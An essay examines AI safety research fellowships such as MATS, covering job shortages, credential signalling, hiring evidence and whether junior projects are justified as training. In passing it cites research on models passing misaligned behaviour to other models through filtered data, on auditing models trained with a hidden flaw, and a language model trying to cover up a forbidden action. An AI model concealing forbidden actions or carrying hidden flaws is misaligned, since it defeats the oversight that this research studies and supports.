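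Clay, who traced fellows through LinkedIn, argues that the field causes some of these shortages. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, Clay knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers. Someone at the 94th percentile for research who just misses a fellowship might be at the 99th for government work or advocacy. The field may lose that person and later fill a policy job with a former research fellow who is better at research.

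One reader with long hiring experience disagreed about managers. They had taught technical people to manage, but did not think they could teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities well. Żurek examined 349 leadership postings and found research among the main skills in only 8.6% of them, which is some evidence for Clay's view. But those labels leave out secondary skills, and a director may need to understand research without doing any.

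### One fellowship after another

Some trained people stay in the field by moving to another fellowship. Among the 647 alumni in Clay's data, 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did another afterwards. The totals imply that about 13 people had done at least three fellowships. Kidd has said that around 10% of each MATS cohort had attended MATS before, and compared this to undergraduates taking several internships.

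The comparison is fair for someone who uses a second fellowship to try a different kind of research, but less reassuring for someone who applies because nobody will hire them. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni stay in AI safety, but Bene suggested in a 2026 comment that many of them may be moving between temporary positions, as postdocs do in universities. MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension is consistent with this, since few fellows had found jobs at safety organisations, but it covered only 18 people.

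A second fellowship also uses a place and a mentor's time, and the repeat fellow probably learns less from it than a newcomer would. A programme could check whether repeat fellows find permanent jobs sooner afterwards than similar people who kept applying for jobs instead.

### Trainees who go to work on capabilities

A trained person without a safety job has skills that AI companies will pay for. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, called it a real concern that programmes might produce more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, and that some of these researchers would end up advancing capabilities.

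In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of alumni had capabilities jobs, or 4.1% with two late replies included. The ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job implies a share of about 10% if 80% of alumni work in safety. All of these figures are probably too low, since people who leave the field are harder to trace.

The figures also don't show why people left. Most fellows in the spring 2024 extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do safety work at a frontier lab and succeeded. One fellow joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. There are second-hand reports of other people who couldn't find safety jobs and took capabilities jobs instead, and of MATS fellows joking that they might have to.

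Training sometimes leads people into capabilities work. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped at recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left wanting to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

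Some trainees would have worked in the technology industry anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done without the programme, 21% mentioned a technology company that did not work on alignment. And if OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a former trainee who works there has added little to AI capabilities. But by the same reasoning, a programme deserves less credit for placing trainees in safety jobs.

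### Alumni who create posts

Kidd responds to the shortage of jobs by saying that some alumni will create them. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. A commenter on Kidd's post explained why displacement may be less of a problem for founders. An ordinary hire's contribution depends on how much better they are than the next candidate, while a founder's depends on whether the organisation and its jobs would otherwise exist.

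New organisations still need experienced people, and may take them from existing ones. If a senior researcher leaves one team to found another, the total amount of supervision available stays the same. Another commenter generally advised people to get experience in the field before founding an organisation, and struggled to think of one that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo had such a co-founder when it started.

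Kidd wanted the field to grow at least tenfold in eight years, which requires about 33% growth a year. By Kidd's figures, applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of researchers at work was growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be six times as large after eight years and would take just over ten years to grow tenfold.

Founders would have to create many jobs to close the gap. Żurek guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that fewer survive. If 20 survive and each hires five people within two years, they create 100 jobs, while at least 2,000 people finish fellowships every year. Alumni who become supervisors take longer to help. If someone needs three years in a job before they can supervise two juniors, a fellow who finishes in 2026 makes room for the first two in 2029.

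Programmes could shorten the wait by recruiting people who have already led teams. Żurek thinks new programmes aimed at more senior people could still do a lot of good. An engineer with ten years' experience might be able to supervise juniors within months of learning the field. That person would probably learn more from project C than from B, because they already know how to run careful experiments but not what a safety team needs to find out.

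## Research output and contacts as hiring credentials

There are four or five new research fellows for every advertised research post, and employers have to choose between them without being able to see their ability directly. A finished project gives employers some evidence. A newcomer who completes project B, the small network, may gain a paper and a mentor who will vouch for them, and either could get them a job even if the summer taught them nothing. The job would benefit the newcomer, but whether it benefits alignment research depends on who would otherwise have been hired.

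### Spence's signalling model

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a qualification can raise people's pay without making them better at their work, as long as it is easier for able people to get. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, an MIT lecture note, gives a small numerical example about schooling that applies equally well to research papers.

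Suppose half of all juniors would produce two units of research a year and the other half one, and employers cannot tell them apart. Writing a paper takes effort worth 0.55 units for a stronger junior and 1.1 for a weaker one, who gets stuck more often. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a paper and 1 to anyone without, the extra 1 in pay is worth the effort only for stronger juniors, so only they write papers. Employers then find that people with papers do produce two units, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

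Nobody in this example learned anything, and both groups are worse off than they would be without papers, when employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With papers, the stronger juniors keep 2 − 0.55 = 1.45 and the weaker ones get 1. If only one stronger junior stopped writing papers, employers would take them for a weaker one. If only one junior in five is strong, the average falls to 1.2 and the strong gain from signalling, but the others lose more in total than the strong gain.

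Real projects usually teach something and produce findings, so they are not pure signals. But when a fellow gets a job because of a paper, an outsider can't tell from the hire alone whether the project taught them a lot or nothing.

### Moving a job or matching a person to it

Spence's later survey of these models, *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), described several situations in which people with more education hold better jobs. Education may have made them more productive, or only shown employers that they already were. Employers may also have used it to ration good jobs among people who would all have done them equally well. Telling these situations apart requires knowing what someone would have produced without the education or in a different job, and ordinary employment records don't contain that.

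The rationing case is another instance of the displacement problem. If two junior candidates would do a safety job equally well and the one with a paper gets it, the paper affects who is hired, but the field gains only the value of the paper's findings.

A credential can be more useful when people suit different posts. Suppose a theorist and an engineer apply for a theory post and an engineering post, and each would do three units of work in the right post and one in the wrong post. Assigning them at random yields four units on average, while matching them correctly yields six. If each has to give up half a unit of work to write a paper showing which post they suit, the field still gains one unit.

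Credentials also save employers time. The safety organisation that received 670 applications for one post would need about 170 hours to read them at 15 minutes each, or roughly a month of one person's work. A credential that let it safely set half of them aside would save two weeks. This matters most when the reader is a senior researcher who could have spent the time supervising a junior one.

### What employers say they rely on

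Teichman interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They most valued direct experience of working with a candidate and strong endorsements from trusted colleagues, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because professors praise all their students. A reference from a known safety researcher is more useful because employers have some idea of that person's standards.

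In Barnes's survey, leaders of AI organisations put more emphasis on public work. They strongly urged applicants to share projects and write posts, since employers need evidence that somebody can do the work. The two sets of answers may describe different stages of hiring, since a public project can persuade an employer to talk to a stranger and a reference can then settle whether to hire them. Both sets describe how employers think they hire, without comparing that with the people they actually hired.

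If references matter most, a newcomer's career may gain more from project C, the monitoring question, than from project B. A safety team that uses the newcomer's answer has seen their work firsthand and can hire or recommend them. On project B, only the mentor can give a reference. B is more likely to lead to a paper, but the interviewees ranked papers below references.

Even a trusted mentor may not have seen enough of someone's work to judge their ability. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought three-month projects were often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from people who do well only under close supervision.

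### What predicted performance at MATS

The MATS selection analysis of 2026 compared applicants' credentials, including scores on a standard coding test, with mentors' later ratings of them. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that when an applicant who passed the bar for admission was paired with one who didn't, the first had the higher coding score 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Among fellows, though, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in three successive cohorts. The pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.14, so any positive relationship among fellows is probably small.

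This doesn't show that coding ability is useless, because reviewers in those cohorts could see the coding scores. Applicants with low scores would usually have needed other strengths to get in, so the weak coders among the fellows will tend to be strong in other ways, which hides the value of coding. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got somewhat lower marks for "mission alignment", as one would expect if MATS admitted some brilliant coders with little interest in safety and some average coders with a great deal of interest in it.

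The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That seems right if reviewers use the test to rank strong applicants, but it may still help screen out people who would struggle to write an experiment.

An applicant's publication record was a better predictor. The overview of the analysis calls it the most consistent signal, and MATS's summary of the cross-cohort work states that it predicted both mentors' ratings and later papers. This claim is weakened because reviewers scored publication records in only two of the three cohorts with suitable data. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that no feature was a strong predictor in all three.

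The link with later papers is also unsurprising, as MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* acknowledges, because both measure whether somebody publishes. Mentors' ratings are a better test, and publication record helps only modestly in predicting them. Human reviewers scored applicants on publication record, research independence, technical execution and motivation. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four scores together explained 16 to 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Counts from a language model that sorted the skills on each résumé into "familiar", "applied" and "expert" explained about 5 or 6%, though the sorting was only a simplified part of the system MATS later used. An employer who hires on publications will probably get somebody who publishes more, but can be much less sure that a mentor would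 think well of their research.

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but one overall impression accounts for most of the variation in the four marks. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every mark. Some fellows may really be good at everything, but it is less obvious why technical skill should go with commitment to a mission.

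Teichman's interviewees wanted fellows to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. All four assessments could easily reflect the mentor's overall opinion of the fellow. Employers would probably learn more if mentors had to answer concrete questions, such as whether the fellow ever abandoned an experiment without prompting, or how the fellow compares with the last five people the mentor supervised.

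Comparisons with named predecessors would also help with drifting standards. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* claims that fellows' mentor ratings and coding scores have consistently risen, but the selection analysis found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four recent cohorts. The rise may have come earlier, or mentors may expect more as fellows improve, in which case a seven now indicates a stronger fellow than it used to.

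### How alumni explain their own success

In the table from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, skill is the most frequently named way the programme helped, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé and 13 for one-to-one support from MATS staff. In its written commentary, MATS concluded that connections and stronger résumés dominated and that alumni named skill less often, but the table is the better guide.

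The commentary would be defensible if it had grouped the answers. Résumé, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. But the same person could have made several of those mentions, so the total doesn't show that most alumni owed more to credentials than to learning.

Alumni may also misjudge how much each benefit mattered. They know when they have learned to do something new, but they rarely see what a mentor tells an employer in private, so they could be underrating references. On the other hand, those who got a job soon after the fellowship could easily credit the new line on their résumé, even if the employer hired them for other reasons. At most, the survey shows that alumni regard help with getting hired as a large part of what MATS gave them.

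### Contacts and the people without them

Contacts can lead to work. For example, a fellow might help someone at the next desk with a broken experiment, and they write something together. One of them later joins a safety organisation, and when the team is hiring, a colleague asks whether they know anybody good. The employer learns about the candidate's everyday work, which application forms don't show, and the candidate hears about a job that may never have been advertised. Marius Hobbhahn found some of Apollo's first staff at MATS in much this way.

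The same process passes over people whom nobody in the field has met. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. Only 250 of them (11%) had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of this group as people they wanted, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, so the group made up 26% of those ranked.

Part of that gap surely reflects experience, because people who know a safety researcher well enough to ask for a reference have often done some safety research. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65, only slightly above the 7.31 average for the 54 without one. Once the analysts had the reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions. The comparison covers a single cohort and leaves out everyone MATS rejected,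 including any excellent applicants who lacked such a referee.

Spence described a general form of this problem in 1981. When employers rely on a signal, the biggest losers are able people who find it hard to acquire, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as family income. Spending a summer in Berkeley may be much harder for somebody with children and a full-time job than for a recent graduate. Immigration rules can add to the difficulty. Under the terms on MATS's *Summer 2025* programme page, people who needed a J-1 visa could attend part-time remotely or from the UK, but not in the United States. Barnes's respondents advised applicants to meet people at events, especially in Washington, which is easiest for those who already live nearby.

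### Screening as a service

A programme that identifies good researchers can help the field even if it teaches them nothing. Employers underprovide this service for the reason Becker gave for general training. An employer that hires an unknown junior pays for the whole trial. If the junior turns out to be excellent, other employers soon notice, and the first employer keeps only part of the benefit because it has to match their offers.

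In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested this in an online marketplace by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers and giving them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and more detailed evaluations improved it further. Under what Pallais considers plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the experiment's cost, so some of these workers' ability had been going unused. Online tasks are much easier to assess than research, but the problem of who pays for the information is the same.

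Admission to a fellowship can give employers some evidence of a fellow's ability before the fellow has done any research. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If MATS selects for ability at all, admission to the 2025 cohort is stronger evidence of ability than admission to the 2022 cohort.

But screening doesn't require a three-month research project. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. *New talent is coming to AI safety* raises the possibility of joint recruitment, or a shared list of candidates who have already qualified, so that ten organisations don't each test the same person. If screening is the main reason for a fellowship, a funder should compare it with these cheaper options.

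The choice of project also affects how much an employer can learn. In this invented example, half of all newcomers can work independently.

| | Independent newcomers who finish | Other newcomers who finish | Chance that a finisher is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project B | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Project C | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Almost everyone finishes B, so an employer learns almost nothing when a newcomer finishes it. Finishing C is much better evidence. But 40% of the independent newcomers fail to finish C, and an employer who knew only that a newcomer had failed would put the chance that the newcomer is independent at 33%. A mentor who watched the attempt could explain that the newcomer did well but the question turned out to be too hard, which is another reason to prefer a detailed reference to a list of outputs.

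### Papers in three months

At the end of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. A newcomer who feels they need a paper will look for a question they can answer in a summer, with a result that reviewers will recognise as finished. Project B is ideal for this. Project A, the replication, is riskier because a successful replication may seem too dull to publish. On project C, the safety team may want a short memo instead of a paper.

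A mentor may notice that a fellow has chosen a less valuable question because it will be finished sooner, and still go along with it because a paper helps the mentor's record too. The loss is easy to miss because each project looks reasonable. If a hundred fellows each write a paper on a question worth 20% less than the best one available, the field loses as much as if twenty of them had produced nothing.

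Rushing to publish may not produce a paper in time for job applications. In the MATS publication data, 12 of 87 fellows from one cohort had published anything after about six months, while 26 of 42 from an earlier cohort had done so after about two years. A fellow who applies for jobs straight after the programme will therefore usually have a draft at best, and the employer will have to rely on the mentor's opinion of it. Programmes could reduce the pressure to publish quickly by telling fellows this at the start, and by publishing mentors' accounts of good work on research questions that proved unproductive.

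### When a paper costs little to produce

Spence's model also shows what happens when AI makes papers easier to write. Suppose the effort needed to write a paper falls to 0.1 for a weaker junior and 0.05 for a stronger one. Both will now write one, so employers can't use it to tell them apart. If employers demanded eleven papers instead, the effort would be 1.1 for the weaker junior and 0.55 for the stronger one, as before. Employers could then tell them apart again, though somebody would have to read many more papers. But demanding more papers won't work if AI makes writing them equally easy for both juniors.

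The closest evidence comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for short tasks. Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, clients valued tailoring much less, and it stopped predicting whether the worker would succeed.

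Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about workers' ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and without evidence of their ability, employers chose cheaper ones. These percentages are simulated and don't measure AI's actual effect on hiring.

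Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, observed the change more directly. In April 2023 the same website gave some of its users a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. In a version of the paper dated November 2026, they report that the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from a client fell by 52% after the tool's launch. The workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. Clients relied more on the website's score for past work, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in overall hiring or wages.

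There seems to be no comparable study of how employers treat papers, which are much harder to fake than cover letters. Readers can check a paper's claims and run its code to see whether it reproduces the results. But AI can now do much of the work in a small project like A or B, including the write-up, so a finished paper is weaker evidence that its author can do research than it was in 2023.

AI has already affected how people apply for research training. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the summer 2026 applicants it checked. Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose main statement of reasoning was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose statement was classified as human-written. The program makes mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English, and the analysis doesn't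 show whether reviewers disliked AI-written answers or the answers were simply worse. MATS had told applicants for summer 2025 not to use language models unless a task allowed it. It also sent referees its own questions instead of asking for letters.

If employers react as Freelancer.com's clients did, they will give more weight to past jobs and to people they trust. That would help someone who did project C for a safety team but hurt a newcomer who knows nobody in the field, for whom a good paper used to be a way in. Employers could keep that route open by interviewing newcomers about their papers for an hour, asking them to explain why they ran each experiment, which ones they gave up on, and what result would have changed their minds.

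## How training value can hide a weak project

If project B, the study of a tiny network, produces nothing that other researchers want, its mentor can still call the summer a success because the newcomer learned a lot. That may be true, but the mentor could say the same about almost any project, including a badly chosen or executed one.

### Why the defence is hard to refute

Anyone who spends twelve weeks on research learns something. Suppose a programme counts a project as successful if its findings are useful or if the fellow reports learning a lot. If 20% of projects have useful findings, 90% of fellows report learning a lot, and the two are independent, then 92% of projects succeed (1 − 0.8 × 0.1). If none of the findings were useful, the success rate would fall only to 90%, so the people running the programme could hardly notice that it had lost all of its research value.

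The benefits of training also come late. A programme that admits 120 people twice a year will admit another 1,200 before anyone can examine five years of its first cohort's careers. At $43,200 each for stipend and compute, that costs about $52 million. During those years, supporters can tell anyone who doubts the training that it is too early to judge.

The people who judge a programme's training value often run the programme or took part in it. For its report on the spring 2024 extension, MATS surveyed 16 fellows at the end, surveyed and interviewed 18 about five months later, and talked to its own staff. PIBBSS brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety, and its organisers wrote *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, which opens with the programme's "continued success". Insiders know the most about what happened, and MATS did publish unflattering results, such as how few of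 these fellows had found jobs at safety organisations. Still, staff and fellows have little reason to conclude that a programme wasn't worth their time.

### Training as a plan and as an excuse

A mentor who chooses project B as training can say in advance what the newcomer should learn, but may turn out to be wrong. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) openly describes its seasonal fellowships as a chance to understand AI governance better, meet experts, and build skills and a professional profile while doing a research project. A funder who reads this knows it is paying for more than findings.

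A mentor may choose a project for its findings, then call it good training when the findings disappoint. The newcomer may have learned as much as they would have from a project chosen for training, but the learning played no part in the mentor's choice, so it can't show that the choice was good.

A disappointing result also does not show that the choice was bad. A newcomer on project C, the monitoring question, had only an even chance of getting an answer, and a mentor who thought those odds were worthwhile can still defend the choice after the attempt fails. The newcomer's learning adds little to that defence, because they would also have learned something from the alternatives.

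People easily mix up these questions, as an argument about Anthropic's fellowship shows. A critic complained that two of the six papers from one round were not mainly about safety. One was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which found that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. A defender replied that the work was related to safety, that research often goes in unexpected directions, and that it was unreasonable to expect fellows to publish nothing after months of work. The last point is a good reason for publishing the paper, but not for choosing the project or offering a similar one to the next fellow.

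### Poor research in medicine

Medicine has a long record of research that people did partly for their careers. In a *BMJ* editorial, *The scandal of poor medical research*, the statistician Altman (1994) pointed out that most people would condemn a doctor who used the wrong treatment, or the right one wrongly. He asked what they should think of researchers who use the wrong techniques, misinterpret their results or report them selectively. He called for "less research, better research, and research done for the right reasons".

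Smith (2014), in *Medical research—still a scandal*, looked back at Altman's editorial after twenty years and feared that things had got worse. Smith had edited the journal when the editorial appeared. Altman had written that researchers feel their careers require them to do studies they are ill equipped for, "and nobody stops them". Smith took this to mean that amateurs were doing too much of the research because they needed it to advance as doctors. *Poor Medical Research* (2014), a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post, repeats Smith's account of the cause.

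These are the opinions of two experienced people, and neither measured how much of the flawed research came from trainees. The flaws themselves were well documented. In 1966 Schor, a statistician, and Karten, a medical student, assessed 295 publications from ten widely read medical journals and judged that almost 73% of the reports drew conclusions without valid justification. Karten's role shows that a student can also do research that exposes other people's mistakes.

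Fellowships differ from the system Altman described because fellows compete for the chance to do research, and each has a mentor who can stop a bad study. But many fellows also feel they need a paper to get hired, and the mentor may want the paper too.

Altman's complaint was mostly about faulty methods, such as poor designs and small samples. Project B has a different weakness. A newcomer could carry it out perfectly and still produce findings that nobody needs. Reviewers can reject a paper for bad statistics, but they don't reject a sound one because its author should have spent the summer on a different project.

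### The training argument for interpretability

Interpretability is the obvious place to look for this problem, because so many newcomers to alignment start there. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments for how understanding models' internals might reduce the risk of catastrophe, including checking models for deception, helping regulators and speeding up other alignment research. Training junior researchers is not among them. The closest argument is that clear examples of dangerous behaviour might convince sceptics and get more people to work on alignment, but this benefit depends on what the research finds.

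So someone who defends project B as training is making an argument that Nanda did not list. The argument may still be good, since Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and didn't intend it to be complete. But Nanda's 19 reasons don't support project B unless its findings also help with one of them.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argues against most of the proposed theories of impact but names outreach as the best case for interpretability so far. It also argues that interpretability tries to serve too many aims at once, and that people do better by pursuing each aim separately. By that reasoning, a programme should look for the best engineering exercise if it wants good engineers, and for the best safety project if it wants safer models. A single project might be both, but a mentor who settles for a fairly good exercise with fairly useful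 findings may get weaker training and weaker research than separate projects would provide.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the post, arguing in the comments that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance, any more than Galileo could have listed the practical uses of astronomy. But Ngo also thought, based on Segerie's figures on junior researchers' projects, that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability. These positions are compatible, since a field can be well worth studying and still attract too many beginners.

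An organiser of ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning engineering for safety work, defended its final projects in the same discussion. The organiser said the projects were meant to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group, and that ARENA had not planned to require safety topics. This is the planned kind of training, and it is a reasonable defence of a short project at the end of a course. It applies less well to a project that takes a whole summer and uses scarce mentor time.

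According to the organiser, participants chose interpretability because many had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work on it, and it seemed a good way to get a feel for research and improve their engineering. The organiser mentions nobody who compared it with other topics that could have taught the same skills.

Segerie later took back some of the criticism and became more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret, while representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering that activity directly. MATS fellows had worked on both kinds of method, so junior researchers may have helped weaken the case against junior interpretability projects. Segerie still thought the post was right about the field's priorities.

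Since then, two leading teams have changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. They now try to solve problems directly and use experiments to measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems.

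Both teams still want people who can study a model's internals. The shift therefore strengthens the case for teaching newcomers interpretability, though it weakens the case for using a clock network to do so. A newcomer could learn many of the same methods by investigating why a language model tried to cover up a forbidden action, the kind of question Anthropic's team now needs to answer.

### What determines the mix of projects

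For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and wanted to see where the field was "betting on training the next line of researchers". The first theme Garg discusses in the results is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal procedures.

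Any count like this needs careful weighting. SPAR alone offered more than 130 part-time projects in spring 2026, while a single MATS stream can occupy several people full-time, so a total that counts each listing once would mostly reflect SPAR. The lists also show what mentors offered rather than what fellows finished.

A research theme could be popular because it is important, because many mentors work on it or because it is easy to teach. There is some evidence for each. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have interpretability teams, which suggests that well-informed people consider it important. An organiser announcing a reading group on Segerie's post described interpretability as easy to teach, publishable in ordinary scientific venues and requiring very little to get started, though this is only one person's impression.

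The evidence about mentors is somewhat stronger. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. MATS evidently did not think its mix of projects was ideal, and choosing different mentors was one of the few ways to change it. Helping new researchers and advancing their own projects were among the benefits mentors reported most often, and a mentor who volunteers partly to advance an interpretability project will offer that kind of project.

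Comparing Garg's four programmes could help to separate these explanations, because they admit people at different stages. If ease of teaching matters most, simple interpretability projects should be more common in the programmes that take more beginners. If the supply of mentors matters most, each programme's mix of projects should match its mentors' specialities. If importance matters most, projects like B should have become rarer after the two companies changed direction.

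### Trainees whose findings mattered

Several fellows' papers are evidence that juniors can do more than practise, although some people defend weak projects by arguing otherwise. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the effect that a newcomer tries to replicate in project A. Anthropic describes the study as a fellows' project, and two experienced researchers supervised it. A teacher model can pass on misaligned behaviour as well as a fondness for owls, even when the training data is carefully filtered. This matters to companies that train new models on the output of old ones.

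Nina Panickssery's project at MATS in summer 2023 became *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method compares a model's internal activity on pairs of examples that show opposite behaviours, then adds the average difference to that activity to push the model towards one of the behaviours. According to MATS, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and Panickssery joined Anthropic. The sparse autoencoder paper on MATS's list of research found interpretable features and used them to locate the causes of one behaviour more precisely than earlier methods had.

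MATS also credits its summer 2024 cohort with contributions to a paper on debate between AI systems that won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. ICML chose its papers in the spring, before the cohort started, so the summer programme can't have produced this work, though the fellows may have done it earlier as trainees.

These examples show that a project can train somebody and produce findings that other people use, so a mentor who proposes B should explain why this particular newcomer needs something easier. They don't show what a typical newcomer can do, because they are a few highlights from a programme with more than 215 publications, and fellows aren't always beginners. PIBBSS reported that its more senior fellows in 2024 produced more sophisticated and complete research.

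Panickssery's project is a useful comparison when applying the substitution test to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the study of small networks from the summer 2022 cohort. Both projects required guessing how a model represents something, intervening inside the model and checking what happened. Panickssery's findings applied directly to a language model that people used, but the 2022 fellows could not have done that project because Meta did not release Llama 2 until July 2023. A mentor who offers a new study of a tiny network in 2026 has many more alternatives to consider.

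Replications also do better on this test than they first appear to. The original study reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Schrodi and colleagues then found the effect in one of Google's open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the choice of training method could matter a great deal to anyone trying to avoid the effect.

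The earlier comparison valued project A's findings at 0.05 researcher-years, assuming it would only repeat a known result. A newcomer who also varied the training method could learn most of the same skills and might discover when the effect occurs. That version of A could easily be worth more than B.

### Making the training claim testable

A mentor can make the claim easier to test by naming, before the project starts, the skill the newcomer should learn and a result that would show they hadn't learned it. Entries for the three projects might look like this.

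| Project | Skill to learn | Sign that the training failed |
|---|---|---|
| A: replication | Finding errors in an experiment | The newcomer can't find a bug that the mentor has planted |
| B: small model | Designing tests of a guess | On a new network, the mentor still has to suggest every test |
| C: monitoring question | Judging whether a difference is real | The newcomer reports a difference that could easily be chance |

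Writing this down would also settle who makes which decisions. In *Arthur Conmy*, a MATS profile for applicants, Conmy writes that steering a project is somewhat easier than teaching somebody to work fast from scratch. A fellow who already works fast and has a mentor to steer the project could finish a good paper without getting much better at either skill. The fellow would learn more by agreeing with the mentor at the start to, for example, choose every experiment after week six.

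There is little evidence yet that naming a skill in advance improves projects. The nearest examples concern research aims and output. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a workshop in summer 2023 that asked researchers to think through what they hoped to achieve by studying models' internals, and why. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to produce a safety paper as first or joint first author. It later reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. Because the target was public, outsiders can see that Anthropic fell short of it. But a fellow could meet that target with a paper that nobody needed and that taught them little.

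#### When to stop

A stopping rule limits the time lost to a bad choice of project. Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs weekend research sprints that anyone can join and offers fellowships to develop promising work further. Its *About* page lists more than 1,700 sprint projects and over 60 publications. Even if every publication began in a sprint, only about one project in 28 led to one. Participants in the other 27 spent a weekend on them instead of a summer. But a weekend sprint favours questions that give quick results, which are not always the important ones.

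Longer fellowships have fewer natural places to stop. MATS reviews fellows before its extension, but by then they have finished the main programme. A mentor could instead review the project after three or four weeks and ask whether they would still choose it given what they now know, ignoring the time already spent. If the findings no longer look promising, the project should continue only if the newcomer is still learning the skill named at the start.

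#### Scoring findings and training separately

Scoring the training and the findings separately would stop good training from hiding poor findings. One mentor told PIBBSS that a fellow's output was "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". This is more informative than calling the paper excellent, because it implies that about 30% of papers in the area were better. The rating would be more convincing from somebody with no connection to the programme, especially since the organisers chose it as a highlight.

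The person who scores the findings should not know that a trainee wrote the paper, or they may make allowances. Somebody else should score the training by testing the skill the project was meant to teach. If one person gave both scores, the halo effect in MATS mentors' ratings would probably appear here too. With separate scores, a funder could see that a project scored 2 out of 10 for findings and 8 for training, and ask whether another project could have scored 6 and 8.

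#### Replications and shared studies

Replications make good student projects if somebody needs the result. Anthropic lists an open-source replication of a model from its auditing research. In that research, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and others try to find it. People outside the company can now practise auditing on the replica. A mentor can look for similar projects by asking which published results other researchers would use if they had a working public version.

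Medical trainees have also pooled their efforts. Surgical trainees in the West Midlands led the ROSSINI trial, which randomised 760 patients at 21 British hospitals to test a plastic device that surgeons used to protect the edges of abdominal wounds. In 2013 the trial found that the device did not reduce infections. A trainee working alone at one hospital could not have recruited nearly enough patients to show that.

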